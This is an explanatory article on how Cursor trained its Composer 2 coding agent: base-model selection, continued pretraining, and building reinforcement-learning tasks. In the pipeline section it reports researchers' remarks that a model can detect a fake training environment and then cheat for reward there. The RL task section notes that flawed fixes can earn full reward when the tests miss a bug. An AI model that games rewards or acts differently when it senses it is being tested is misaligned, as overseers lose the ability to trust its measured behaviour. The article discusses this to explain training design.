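# How Cursor Trained Composer 2: Continued Pretraining and Reinforcement Learning on Long Coding Tasks

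## What Composer 2 is and how it was made, in outline

Composer 2 is a language model that writes and repairs software. Cursor, a San Francisco company whose legal name is Anysphere, released it on 19 March 2026 for use in its code editor, also called Cursor. A programmer types a request in plain English, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and the model searches the codebase, changes files, runs commands and reads the output on its own until it has finished. Such a system is usually called a coding agent. Cursor counted more than a million daily users of the editor at the launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Cursor launches programming-optimized Composer 2 model* (2026).

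Cursor made Composer 2 by further training Kimi K2.5, a model whose parameters anyone can download. The training had two phases. In the first, the model trained on a large body of text, mostly code. In the second, it attempted programming tasks and Cursor's software scored the attempts.

### Why a reseller trained its own model

Cursor released its first coding assistant in 2023 and for two years relied on other companies' models, chiefly those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to TechTalks' *Why Cursor’s custom coding LLM challenges AI giants* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic then released their own coding agents, so Cursor was buying from its competitors. Bloomberg's *AI Coding Startup Cursor Plans New Model to Rival Anthropic* (2026) described Composer 2 as an attempt to keep up with them.

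Cursor's staff give technical reasons, the first of which was speed. The company already had a small model, Cursor Tab, that completes code as the programmer types. *Composer*, Cursor's announcement of the first model in the line, explains that experience with Tab suggested developers often want the smartest model that is still fast enough to use interactively. Cursor tested a fast prototype agent, codenamed Cheetah, then released a smarter version as Composer. By the company's own measurements, Composer generated text four times faster than models of similar ability.

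In *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, compared a model to a storage drive because its weights can hold only so much information. Cassano argued that Cursor may as well use all of that space for software engineering inside Cursor, the only task it cares about. Cassano credited this specialisation for a price an order of magnitude below that of Opus, Anthropic's large model. Training can also teach the model to use Cursor tools that are hard to describe briefly in a prompt.

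The interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that small specialised coding models had existed before and that large general ones had overtaken them. Cassano replied that the big laboratories also train heavily on code, so their models are already partly specialised, and that a model with finite capacity can absorb more code if it does not also have to learn other material.

The argument about storage calls for some caution, because Cursor started from a general-purpose model of about a trillion parameters, Kimi K2.5, and kept it at that size. Kimi K2.5 had already learned about other subjects, and it is hard to measure how much of that knowledge was later replaced by code. The low price also has other causes. Kimi K2.5 was already cheap to run for its size before Cursor trained it, and a list price includes whatever margin the seller chooses. The argument about speed and tools is stronger because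 it doesn't depend on assumptions about what the weights contain.

### From predicting text to using tools

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. It takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To produce text, software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

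In pretraining, developers run a model over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. Continued pretraining continues this process on a pretrained model, with text chosen for a purpose. Fine-tuning is a looser term for training an existing model further towards a narrower use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), which needs no worked examples, the model makes attempts, each attempt is scored, and an update to the weights makes the behaviour in the better attempts more likely. The scorer can be another language model or a mechanical check, such as whether the code compiles.

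Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain a large set of sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them to process each token. The model uses only about 30 billion of its trillion parameters for any one token, so it can store a great deal of information and still need only about as much computation per token as a far smaller model.

Everything the model takes into account at once has to fit in its context window. SiliconANGLE reported that Composer 2's window holds 200,000 tokens. That is the length of a couple of novels, but source files and test logs use it up quickly.

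A model only produces text, so it needs the software around it, called the harness, to do things like open files. The harness assembles the prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a description of the available tools. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names the tool and its inputs. The harness then carries out the operation and adds the result to the context. The tools in Cursor's harness read and edit files, search for an exact string, search the whole codebase by meaning and run terminal commands.

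### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a programmer notices that an online shop's monthly order export leaves out everything sold on October 31st, and asks the agent to fix it.

The model's first call searches for code that handles the monthly export, and the harness returns the names of three files. The second call reads the most likely one. The code there keeps every order with a time before `month_end`, but a function in the same file sets `month_end` to midnight at the start of the 31st, so the export omits that day's sales. The third call edits the function to return midnight at the end of the 31st. This seems right, but when the fourth call runs the project's tests, one fails because the invoicing code uses the same function to print a due date, and its invoices now show 1 November. The fifth call reads the failing test. The sixth restores the function and changes the comparison in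 the export instead. The seventh adds a test with an order from the 31st, and the eighth runs all the tests again. They pass, and the model writes the programmer a short closing message.

At every step the model works from the whole record so far, including the failed test, so a later action can correct an earlier one. The record grows with each step, and a session of eight tool calls is short. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which ran the model for Cursor during RL, told Sequoia Capital that a training session might take about 50 turns. Tessl reported Cursor's claim that Composer 2 can handle jobs requiring hundreds of actions.

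Cursor's researchers describe such a session in the notation of RL. The task arrives as a prompt $x$. The model produces actions $a_1, \ldots, a_T$, and the tools answer with responses $y_1, \ldots, y_T$. In the shop example $T$ is 8, $a_1$ is the search call and $y_1$ is the list of three files. The model in this role is a policy, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. It gives each possible next action a probability that depends on everything so far, and the harness receives one action drawn from that distribution:

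$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x, a_1, y_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, y_{t-1})$$

An action is a string of tokens, so its probability is the product of the probabilities of those tokens, each given all the text before it. A rollout is one complete attempt, from $x$ to $y_T$. When it ends, the training software inspects the final state of the codebase and assigns a reward, a single number. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to maximize the average reward over many tasks and attempts.

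A single reward at the end of a rollout doesn't distinguish good actions from bad ones. In the shop example, the mistaken third action and the sound sixth one would receive the same reward. Cursor later acknowledged this problem in *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a post on the successor model, calling the final reward "a noisy signal for where it went wrong". The noise gets worse when a rollout has hundreds of actions.

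The notation also shows that the model controls only part of a rollout. Training changes the policy, and therefore the actions, but the responses come from the tools and the codebase. The model learns whatever habits lead to higher reward given the responses it receives.

### The pipeline and the principle behind it

Cursor continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on a mix of data that emphasises code, at what Cassano called almost the scale of pretraining itself. This phase taught the model about software libraries and common patterns in code, along with some general knowledge from web pages. Cursor then trained the model with RL. Its systems repeatedly started large numbers of simulated Cursor sessions, let the model work through each task with real tools, scored the results, updated the weights and sent the new weights back to the machines running the sessions. Cassano distinguished the two phases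 by correctness. Pretraining teaches a model to write code, but not specifically code that works, because the training text contains both working and broken code. RL trains the model to write code that works, and also teaches it to call tools properly and find its way around a codebase.

Throughout the design, Cursor tried to train the model in conditions as close as possible to those in which people will use it. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, the Cursor researcher Sasha Rush describes RL in realistic Cursor sessions, with the same tools and harness as the released model and a range of problems that reflects what developers ask for. If, for example, the search tool returned ten results in training but three in the product, the model would have practised with a tool that its users do not have.

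Cassano gave a less obvious reason for the principle. A model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake, and it then behaves differently than it would in production, trying tricks that earn reward only in the fake environment. Dzhulgakov said that "RL is really good at encouraging cheating." Both worked on the system, but neither gave figures. Their account fits the notation above, since training reinforces any trick that raises the reward, whether or not it helps a programmer.

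Realistic training takes a lot of computing power because every rollout needs its own working copy of a developer's machine. Cursor already had to run hundreds of thousands of these copies at once for the first Composer. Even then, the simulation can't fully match real use. A real programmer may interrupt, change the request halfway or dislike a solution that passes every test, but a simulated session has to use a scoring rule in place of that person.

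### What was new in Composer 2

Cursor released the first Composer on 29 October 2025, together with version 2.0 of its editor (Simon Willison, *Composer*, 2025). It announced Composer 1.5 on 9 February 2026 (post reproduced in TestingCatalog, *Cursor launches Composer 1.5 with upgrades for complex tasks*, 2026). According to Plushcap's summary of the announcement, *Introducing Composer 1.5*, the company scaled RL 20 times further on the same pretrained model. Composer 1.5 also generated "thinking tokens", text in which the model reasons about the code before it acts, and could summarise its own work to continue when its context ran out. Cursor released Composer 2 on 19 March and published a technical report on its training on 25 March.

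Before Composer 2, Cursor had improved its agent by RL alone. Composer 2 was the company's first release built on a continued pretraining run, according to the launch announcement as reported in i-SCOOP's *Cursor Composer 2 puts the focus on long horizon coding*. Cassano described this as improving the model through both continued pretraining and RL, where Composer 1 had relied only on RL.

Comparing Composer 2 with Composer 1.5 is nevertheless a poor test of what continued pretraining contributes. Kimi K2.5 dates from January 2026, three months after the first Composer, so Composer 1 and 1.5 must have started from a different model. For Composer 2, Cursor changed the starting model, added continued pretraining, and then ran RL afresh. Any gain over Composer 1.5 combines the effects of all three, and separating them requires experiments that vary one thing at a time.

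### The company and the product since then

By spring 2026 a shortage of computing power was holding back Cursor's training, according to the company's announcement of a partnership with SpaceX that gave it the use of xAI's Colossus data centre. SpaceX later bought the company in an all-stock deal valued at 60 billion dollars, which took effect on 14 August 2026 and made Anysphere a wholly owned subsidiary, as Nordqvist (2026) reported in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*. On 30 November SpaceX renamed the app Grok Build but kept Cursor's agent harness, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. Composer models are still available. Cursor removed its documentation for Composer 2 on 8 July, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), but its product page, *Composer*, still listed Composer 2.5 in early December.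 Cursor had built Composer 2.5 on the same Kimi K2.5 base and sold it at Composer 2's standard price. When it introduced the larger Grok 4.5, Cursor promised new models of Composer's size.

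## Choosing the base model and continuing its pretraining

Cursor first had to choose a model to start from. This choice fixes the model's size, much of the cost of running it and the way it splits text into tokens. The base model also supplies a lot of knowledge that later training can add to but can't easily replace. Cursor compared several open-weight models and chose Kimi K2.5, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, although another candidate did better on two of Cursor's three tests.

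### The design of Kimi K2.5

Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them, about 3 per cent, for each token, according to Moonshot's technical report, the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026). The dimensions on the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*, explain both figures. The model has 61 layers, 60 of which contain 384 experts each. In each of those 60 layers, a router picks eight experts for each token, and one further expert processes every token. Each expert consists of three grids of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or about 44 million parameters. The 384 experts in each layer therefore add up to 1.01 trillion parameters over the 60 layers, which is almost the whole model. The nine experts that process a token in each layer add up to about 24 billion. Most of the other 8 billion parameters used for a token belong to parts that every token uses, such as the attention mechanism,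 which lets the model draw on earlier tokens.

Moonshot had also used continued pretraining to make the model. It first trained a text-only model, Kimi K2, on 15 trillion tokens. It then took a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, from near the end of that run and trained it on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images, with more emphasis on code than before. The sequences in this stage were 4,096 tokens long. In a last pretraining stage, Moonshot raised the sequence length from 32,768 to 262,144 tokens.

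Moonshot then used supervised fine-tuning and RL to teach the model to follow requests, reason and call tools. It released only the resulting model, so it never published a base model in the strict sense. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), which records what developers make available, found no weights from before this training. Cursor says it started from the open-source checkpoint, which must mean the finished assistant.

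Cursor took a model already trained to act as an agent and trained it further to predict text. This probably weakened some of the behaviours Moonshot had trained into it. That may have mattered little, since Cursor wanted behaviours suited to its own harness and planned a long RL run to teach them. Cursor has published nothing on how the model's behaviour changed during continued pretraining.

### Cursor's three tests

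The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor chose the base model and names two other candidates, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5, also from Chinese developers.

One test, FreshBench, measures knowledge of programming libraries. Cursor searched sessions of its earlier Composer models for moments when the model had to read a library's source code or search the web to continue. Cursor turned what the model had looked up into questions with short answers, and had an agent with web access check the answers. A model that scores well already knows things the earlier models had to look up, so it can skip those lookups and save the user time.

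Another test measures state tracking, the ability to keep up with a file through a long series of edits. It resembles LoCoDiff, a public benchmark that gives the model a file's changes in order and has it write out the final file. Cursor built its version from its monorepo, the single repository that holds the company's code. The test reports the average distance in characters between the model's version and the true file. It doesn't count exact matches because that would penalize one wrong character in a long file as much as losing track of the edits entirely.

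For the remaining test, Cursor joined the files of the monorepo in alphabetical order and measured how well each model predicted the text, using negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gives the actual code a higher probability. A model might predict public code well only because it had memorised it, but the developers of the candidate models cannot have trained on this private code.

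| Model | FreshBench (higher is better) | State tracking distance (lower is better) | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | **83.2%** | 86 | 13.81 million |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | **66** | **11.75 million** |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |

DeepSeek V3.2 had the best results on state tracking and on likelihood, where lower is better and its total was 15 per cent below Kimi K2.5's. Kimi scored highest on FreshBench, four points ahead of GLM-5 and 14 ahead of DeepSeek.

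Cursor also ran FreshBench and the state tracking test on models it could not download, and the results cast some doubt on the state tracking test. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had an average distance of 103 on that test, worse than any of the three candidates, yet it has the highest score in Cursor's table of results on CursorBench, the company's private set of whole coding tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a small and fast model, did far better than all the others, with an average distance of 27. Evidently a model can be an excellent coding agent and still be mediocre at rebuilding a file from memory, since an agent that loses track of a file can usually open it again.

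FreshBench has a different weakness. Cursor chose the questions because earlier Composers could not answer them, so a model related to those Composers would probably miss them too. Cursor's report doesn't name the base model of Composer 1 and 1.5, but if it was related to one of the candidates, the test was harder for that candidate than for the others.

### Why the likelihood is a total

Cursor calls the last test "codebase perplexity", but its table gives a total for the whole codebase, whereas perplexity is normally based on an average per token. The difference matters because each developer has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Kimi K2.5 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, and a model with a different vocabulary will split the same line of code into more or fewer tokens, so their per-token averages aren't directly comparable.

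Perplexity is an average. It takes the negative log-likelihood per token and raises $e$ to that power:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $t_1, \ldots, t_n$ are the tokens of the text. Since $n$ depends on the tokenizer, a model that splits text into many small, easily predicted tokens gets a misleadingly good average. Without the division by $n$, the sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product of the token probabilities. That product is the probability of the whole text, which can be compared between models that split the text differently.

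Suppose one model reads the name `month_end` as two tokens and gives them probabilities of 1/4 and 1/2, while a second reads it as three tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2. Both models give the whole name a probability of 1/8, so the total negative log probability is 3 for each, using base 2 for simplicity. The average per token is 1.5 for the first model and 1 for the second, so their perplexities are about 2.8 and 2. The second model looks better by perplexity, even though both predicted the name equally well.

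Even the total depends somewhat on the tokenizer. Cursor computed it over a rolling window, because a whole monorepo doesn't fit in any model's context window. If Cursor set the length of the rolling window in tokens, a model with longer tokens had more preceding code to work from. The same text can also be split into tokens in several valid ways, and the total counts only the split that the tokenizer produces. Both effects are probably small compared with a gap of 15 per cent.

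Post-training may matter more, because fine-tuning and RL move a model away from plain text prediction, and developers do different amounts of them. Kimi K2.5 was available only in its post-trained form, so its figure of 13.81 million partly reflects Moonshot's post-training. Cursor does not specify which DeepSeek or GLM-5 checkpoint it measured.

### Choosing Kimi K2.5 anyway

Cursor says it chose Kimi K2.5 for its strong overall performance and for practical reasons, such as how efficiently it ran on Cursor's infrastructure. Cursor gives no figures for efficiency.

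In the published results, Kimi K2.5 came first once and second twice, and DeepSeek V3.2 came first twice and third once, so neither is clearly stronger overall. Cursor must have given extra weight to FreshBench or to efficiency. The 14-point gap on FreshBench is a lot of missing library knowledge. But Cursor meant to add that knowledge by training on code, and a weaker model might have caught up, which is an argument for giving the benchmark less weight. Cursor was also going to run the model for a very large number of users, so a modest saving per token could easily outweigh a modest difference in quality.

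Aman Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, gave a simpler account on X in March 2026, saying that Cursor had evaluated many base models on perplexity-based tests and that Kimi K2.5 was the strongest. The table contradicts this, at least for the one likelihood test that Cursor published. Sanger may have meant other tests, or a comparison that excluded DeepSeek V3.2. The technical report is the better source because it includes numbers.

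Cursor deliberately left out benchmarks that test a model as a coding agent. Its researchers found them less predictive of final performance, since RL can change a model's agentic abilities drastically. Going by such scores, Cursor might have chosen GLM-5, which scored 42.7 on CursorBench, over Kimi K2.5, which scored 36.0. After training, Composer 2 scored 61.3, a gain of 25.3 points over Kimi K2.5 and far more than the 6.7 points between the two candidates. This shows that training can change an agent's score a great deal, but not that the initial scores were poor predictors, since GLM-5 might have ended up higher still after the same training.

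Agent scores also depend heavily on the harness. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public set of bug reports in several programming languages, Kimi K2.5 scored 73.0 in Moonshot's tests and 65.1 in Cursor's harness. Such a benchmark partly measures how well the developer prepared its model for one set of tools, and Cursor was about to replace those tools.

Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, object to choosing a base model by likelihood and cite Composer 2 as an example. They argue that a single number can't show whether a model explores a codebase, tests its ideas or recovers from a failed attempt. They built software that runs pretrained models as agents before any training in conversation. It presents the task as a log of thoughts, commands and outputs, which a pretrained model can continue. It supplies the first few steps from another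 model's attempt, without revealing the solution, and gives one short hint if the model repeats itself or tries to submit before changing anything.

They tested six base models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs from open-source projects, in two harnesses. The models fixed between 7 and 38 per cent of the bugs at the first attempt in one harness, and between 4 and 39 per cent in the other. The two rankings mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of about 0.89. But Qwen3.5-9B went from 22 to 33 per cent when only the harness changed, and that kind of instability would worry Cursor.

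Qin and colleagues also found that the models' ranking stayed the same after each received the same light supervised fine-tuning. Cursor's doubt is about RL, which changes a model's behavior much more. Settling this would require repeating the same long RL run on several base models, and few companies would pay for that at a trillion parameters. Outsiders also can't apply the method to Kimi K2.5 as intended, because Moonshot did not release the pretrained weights.

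### Three phases of continued pretraining

Cursor used most of the computing power for this stage on sequences of 32,000 tokens. Developers feed training text to a model in sequences of a fixed maximum length, and when the model predicts a token, it can use only what comes earlier in the same sequence. Longer sequences take more computation per token because the attention mechanism compares each token with all the earlier ones. In a sequence eight times as long, the average token needs eight times as many comparisons. A sequence of 32,000 tokens can hold several source files, which is enough for the model to learn a library's functions or the usual way to write a database query.

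Cursor then ran a shorter training phase on sequences of 256,000 tokens. Kimi K2.5 could already handle that length when Cursor downloaded it, but long training on shorter sequences may make a model worse at using distant text, which Composer 2 needs to do in long sessions. The 256,000-token phase trained the model to use distant text with its changed weights.

Cursor finished with a short round of supervised fine-tuning on selected coding tasks. The model had spent a long time learning to continue files and web pages, but RL needs a model that responds to requests. Cursor has not said who or what wrote the worked examples used for fine-tuning. Cursor also trained some extra layers during the long-sequence phase and the fine-tuning, which let the model produce text faster.

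The training ran on Nvidia's B300 chips in MXFP8, a format that stores numbers in 8 bits to save time and memory. To turn errors into changes of the weights, Cursor used AdamW, a standard optimizer. For each weight, training yields a gradient, which indicates how the loss would change if the weight went up slightly. AdamW keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and another, $v$, of its square, and changes the weight $\theta$ as follows:

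$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon} + \lambda\theta\right)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ makes the steps similar in size for weights with large and small gradients. The term $\lambda\theta$ pulls every weight slightly towards zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Moonshot had trained Kimi K2 with a different optimizer, a version of Muon, which updates each grid of weights as a whole and evens out the update across its directions. Cursor switched to Muon for the continued pretraining of Composer 2.5. Cursor has published no comparison of AdamW and Muon on this model, so it isn't clear whether Composer 2 would have been better with Muon.

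### A log-linear fall in loss

While the model trained, Cursor kept measuring its loss on the company's own code, and reports that the loss fell "log-linearly". In the usual sense of the term, the loss makes a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the amount of training:

$$L(n) = a - b\log n$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens so far, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Each tenfold increase in tokens lowers the loss by the same amount. In an invented example, if the loss is 0.60 after 10 billion tokens and 0.57 after 100 billion, it will be 0.54 after a trillion. The loss therefore falls as much between 1 and 10 per cent of the way through the run as in the remaining 90 per cent.

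The loss was still falling when Cursor stopped training, so a longer run would have lowered it further. But each further drop of the same size would have taken ten times as much training as the last. The formula can't hold forever, since it would eventually make the loss negative, and no model can predict code perfectly.

It is unclear which measure Cursor's chart shows. Cursor calls it evaluation loss on the internal codebase in the text, but training perplexity in the caption, which would measure how well the model predicts the material it is learning from. Evaluation loss is more useful, provided that Cursor kept its own code out of the training data.

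### Does lower loss make a better agent?

Users of Composer 2 need a good coding agent, so continued pretraining is worth the expense only if a model with a lower loss on Cursor's code becomes a better agent after RL. Cursor tested this on a much smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. It is also a mixture-of-experts model, with about 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token.

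The researchers applied their continued pretraining recipe to it with small, medium and large amounts of compute, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same kind of small dataset, then gave each an identical RL run. Checkpoints with lower loss after fine-tuning had higher reward after a fixed number of RL steps. The researchers show these results in a chart and give no numbers in the text.

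A good reason to expect such a result is that in RL the model learns by comparing several attempts at the same task, and if all of them fail, it has no successful attempt to learn from. If a model solves a certain kind of task 1 per cent of the time and makes eight attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.99^8$, or about 8 per cent. If better knowledge of the library raises its success rate to 5 per cent, the chance becomes 34 per cent. A small improvement before RL can make many more tasks useful for training.

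Three checkpoints are still very few. Even if loss and reward were unrelated, three points would fall in the expected order one time in six. RL runs also vary by chance, and Cursor describes only one run per checkpoint. The strength of this evidence therefore depends heavily on how far apart the three rewards are and how much the reward would change if Cursor repeated a run.

The design has other limits:

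- All three checkpoints received some continued pretraining. Cursor mentions no RL run on the original Qwen model, so the experiment compares more of this training with less of it, not with none.
- The checkpoints with lower loss had also seen more code. The experiment can't tell whether the loss itself predicts the reward, or whether both simply follow the amount of training.
- Cursor compared rewards after a fixed number of steps. The better-prepared model may have had a head start that a longer run would have erased.
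- Kimi K2.5 is about 35 times as large as the Qwen model, and the benefit may shrink or grow with size.

The choice of how long to train hardly depends on which of the two quantities affects the reward. Cursor set the amount of training and then saw the reward change, so within its limits this is a real experiment. It best supports the conclusion that more training on code made this small model do better in an RL run of a given length. In its report, Cursor carefully calls the loss "predictive" of the reward. Rush goes further in the shorter summary, writing that a lower pretraining loss improves RL performance and that better base knowledge reliably makes a better agent, but three data points are too few to support "reliably".

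VentureBeat reported that Cursor, at the launch, credited Composer 2's quality gains to continued pretraining. Cursor has not published a comparison between Composer 2 and a version of Kimi K2.5 given the same RL without the continued pretraining.

### Lower loss within one model and between models

If lower loss leads to higher reward, it seems odd to choose Kimi K2.5 over a model whose loss on the same code was 15 per cent lower. The two decisions are compatible, because the Qwen experiment compares versions of a single model. Suppose that the reward $R$ after RL depends on the loss $L$ in a simple way:

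$$R = \alpha_m - \beta L$$

Here $\beta$ is the benefit of a lower loss, and $\alpha_m$ is everything else about model $m$ that affects how well RL works, such as its size, design and what its developer did after pretraining. The Qwen experiment suggests that $\beta$ is positive, but it doesn't show how $\alpha_m$ differs between Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, which Cursor needed to know to choose between them.

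This defense of the choice requires $\alpha$ to vary a lot between models, since otherwise DeepSeek V3.2 should have made the better agent. But if $\alpha$ does vary a lot, likelihood is a poor test for choosing a base, and Cursor had little reason to rely on it. Large variation seems more likely to me, but only because it matches what Cursor did.

Cursor has not reported Kimi K2.5's total on the likelihood test after continued pretraining. A total below 11.75 million would mean the training more than made up for the model's worse starting total.

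### Other evidence on training before RL

How much a developer should invest before RL depends partly on what RL can do. Cursor's researchers cite several papers from 2025 and 2026, including one by Yue and colleagues, which argue that RL mostly makes a model choose more consistently among solutions it could already find. If so, RL can't make up for knowledge the model didn't gain in pretraining. Cursor believes that its own RL did more than this, because the share of tasks solved in at least one of several attempts also rose. Continued pretraining would then mainly give RL a better starting point, rather than limit what it can achieve. The Qwen experiment is consistent with both views, because it stopped each run after the same number of steps.

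Qin and colleagues provide evidence that the kind of data matters as well as the amount. They pretrained a 30-billion-parameter model in five stages and tested nine checkpoints as agents on SWE-bench Verified. At the end of the second stage, the model fixed 10 per cent of the bugs at the first attempt. In the third stage, the researchers added text resembling records of agents at work, and the figure rose to 27 per cent. Two further stages raised it only to 31 per cent. The third stage also lengthened the sequences from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, so the gain can't be attributed to the new data alone.

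They also found that their agent test could separate checkpoints that barely differed on conventional pretraining benchmarks. Loss on a codebase might also fail to show such differences, because a model could become much better at running tests and reading the output without becoming much better at predicting source files. Cursor hasn't said whether its data included records of agents at work, which it could easily collect.

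Moonshot's experience with images suggests that a short fine-tuning phase can be enough after suitable pretraining. The Kimi Team fine-tuned the model on text examples alone and found that it could then use tools on images and keep improving through RL. The team's explanation is that joint pretraining had already connected images with text. In preliminary experiments, adding worked examples with images gave much worse results, possibly because good ones were scarce. Using tools on images is a different skill from coding, but the result suggests that more worked examples don't always help RL.

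### What the model may have forgotten

Training on code changes the same weights that hold everything else the model knows. If the training data contained only code, nothing would stop the model from getting worse at other things, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is to mix in general text, so that training minimises a weighted sum:

$$L = w\,L_{\text{code}} + (1-w)\,L_{\text{general}}$$

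The closer $w$ is to 1, the faster the model specialises and the more likely it is to lose other knowledge. When Moonshot extended Kimi K2, it started from the model's existing data mix and increased the share of code. Cursor describes its own mix as code-dominated, and Cassano mentioned web pages with general knowledge, so $w$ was below 1, but Cursor hasn't disclosed the value.

Cursor would benefit from some forgetting, since Cassano's argument that a model's weights are like a storage drive implies that code should replace other material. But writing software also takes knowledge of whatever the software is for. A programmer changing a payroll system benefits from a model that knows what a tax bracket is, and all users need one that understands vaguely worded requests. Kimi K2.5 can also read images, which helps when a user pastes in a screenshot of a broken page, but Cursor mentions no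 image data in its training mix.

Narrow training does not always harm a model's general knowledge. After the Kimi Team trained Kimi K2.5 by RL on image tasks, the model's score rose from 84.7 to 86.4 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and from 84.3 to 86.4 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. But that model had already been trained on a balanced mix of data, and a long run of next-token training on code poses a greater risk to general knowledge than RL does.

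Cursor could easily answer the question by giving Composer 2 the general tests that Moonshot gave Kimi K2.5, which scored 87.1 on MMLU-Pro in its final form. Cursor's report gives benchmark results only for software work. VentureBeat noted that Cursor's launch materials gave no sign that the model would be available outside its own product, so outsiders could not easily run those tests themselves.

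### What Cursor has not disclosed

Cursor gives the order of the phases, the sequence lengths, the optimizer, the number format and the chips. Another company could not repeat the work from this, because most of the information about the data is missing:

- **Amount.** Cursor gives no token count for any phase. Cassano's remark that the run was almost on the scale of pretraining is the nearest thing to a figure, and it could mean anything from hundreds of billions of tokens to many trillions.
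- **Sources.** Cursor hasn't named the repositories, websites or datasets it used, the licences on the code, or its methods for removing duplicates and bad code.
- **Mixture.** The shares of code, web pages and other text are unknown, as are the shares of different programming languages.
- **Settings.** Cursor has not published the learning rate, which affects how much old knowledge the training overwrites.

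Cursor also did not disclose the additional pretraining and fine-tuning data for its next model, Composer 2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

Cursor's report also doesn't make clear whether the training data included customers' code. The company was unusually well placed to collect it, because its editor sends parts of users' code to its servers. Private code would be valuable for training because other developers' models haven't been trained on it, which is also why Cursor's monorepo made a good test. The concern for customers is that a model can memorise rare passages and reproduce them for someone else. Cursor does use recorded Composer sessions in its research, since it built FreshBench from them, but it doesn't say whether those sessions came from customers or its own staff.

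## Building the tasks and environments for reinforcement learning

Continued pretraining needs only text, but for RL, Cursor needed programming tasks that the model could attempt, computers to run its commands, and a way to score the results. Cursor has published a lot about the computers but very little about the tasks.

### The parts of a task

In the online shop example, the monthly export left out October 31st. To turn that bug into a training task, Cursor would need a copy of the shop's code from before the fix, on a machine with the right libraries and a working test database. The prompt would be the programmer's complaint. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the harness supplements its usual instructions with information about recent files and any earlier messages from the user. The model would also need its usual tools, including web search.

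Finally, something has to score the result, often by running tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes an environment that runs the model's code in a sandbox, a sealed-off machine, and bases the reward on how many tests pass. The score can be misleading if the tests miss a bug. In the shop example, the agent's first repair fixed the export but put the wrong due date on invoices. If the scorer ran only the export's tests, that repair would get the full reward, and training would make similar repairs more likely.

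Cassano told Sequoia Capital that an RL environment consists of the harness, the reward component and the "operating system", meaning the machine and everything on it. The harness is easy to move from one task to another, but the machine is not. The research group Epoch AI notes that an imitation of Excel might support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment commonly supports just one. Cursor never trained on the same prompt twice, so it needed many tasks and probably many environments.

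### Which tasks, and how hard

Cursor chose a mix of tasks to reflect the most common uses of its editor, including many that popular coding benchmarks leave out. Its technical report charts the mix by category. Most Cursor sessions end in changes to files, but users also ask the agent to answer questions, write plans, fix version-control problems or monitor long-running jobs. Cursor said at the first Composer's release that the model had trained on problems where the best response might be a plan or an answer. Ordinary software tests can't score a plan, so these tasks need another scoring method.

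In the later stages of training, Cursor gave more weight to harder tasks. It judged difficulty by simple measures, such as the number of turns and thinking tokens the model used in an attempt.

The likely reason is that the model learns only from differences between attempts. If the scorer simply passes or fails them, a task that the model always solves is as useless as one it always fails. Let $p$ be the model's chance of solving a task and $G$ the number of attempts. The chance of getting at least one success and one failure is

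$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

Dzhulgakov used 16 attempts per task as an example. With that many attempts, a task that the model solves half the time will almost certainly give mixed results, but one that it solves 99 per cent of the time has only a 15 per cent chance of doing so. As the model improves, more tasks become that easy, and most of the computing power spent on them is wasted.

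Turns and thinking tokens are a crude guide to difficulty, because they measure the length of the work. Renaming a function in forty files may take many turns, but it's easy. The share of attempts that succeed is a more direct measure. *FrogNano* (2026), which trained a coding agent with only 4 billion parameters, generated tasks during training and at first aimed for a success rate of one half. It also found that harder tasks didn't necessarily have longer problem descriptions or more test code.

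Cursor hasn't explained how it estimated a task's difficulty. If it never trained on the same prompt twice, it must have made that estimate before using the task, perhaps from an earlier model's attempts or from similar tasks.

### Getting a codebase to run

Some companies sell ready-made RL environments, but Cassano said Cursor doesn't use them. For coding, Cassano suggested taking repositories from GitHub and having a model install whatever each one needs.

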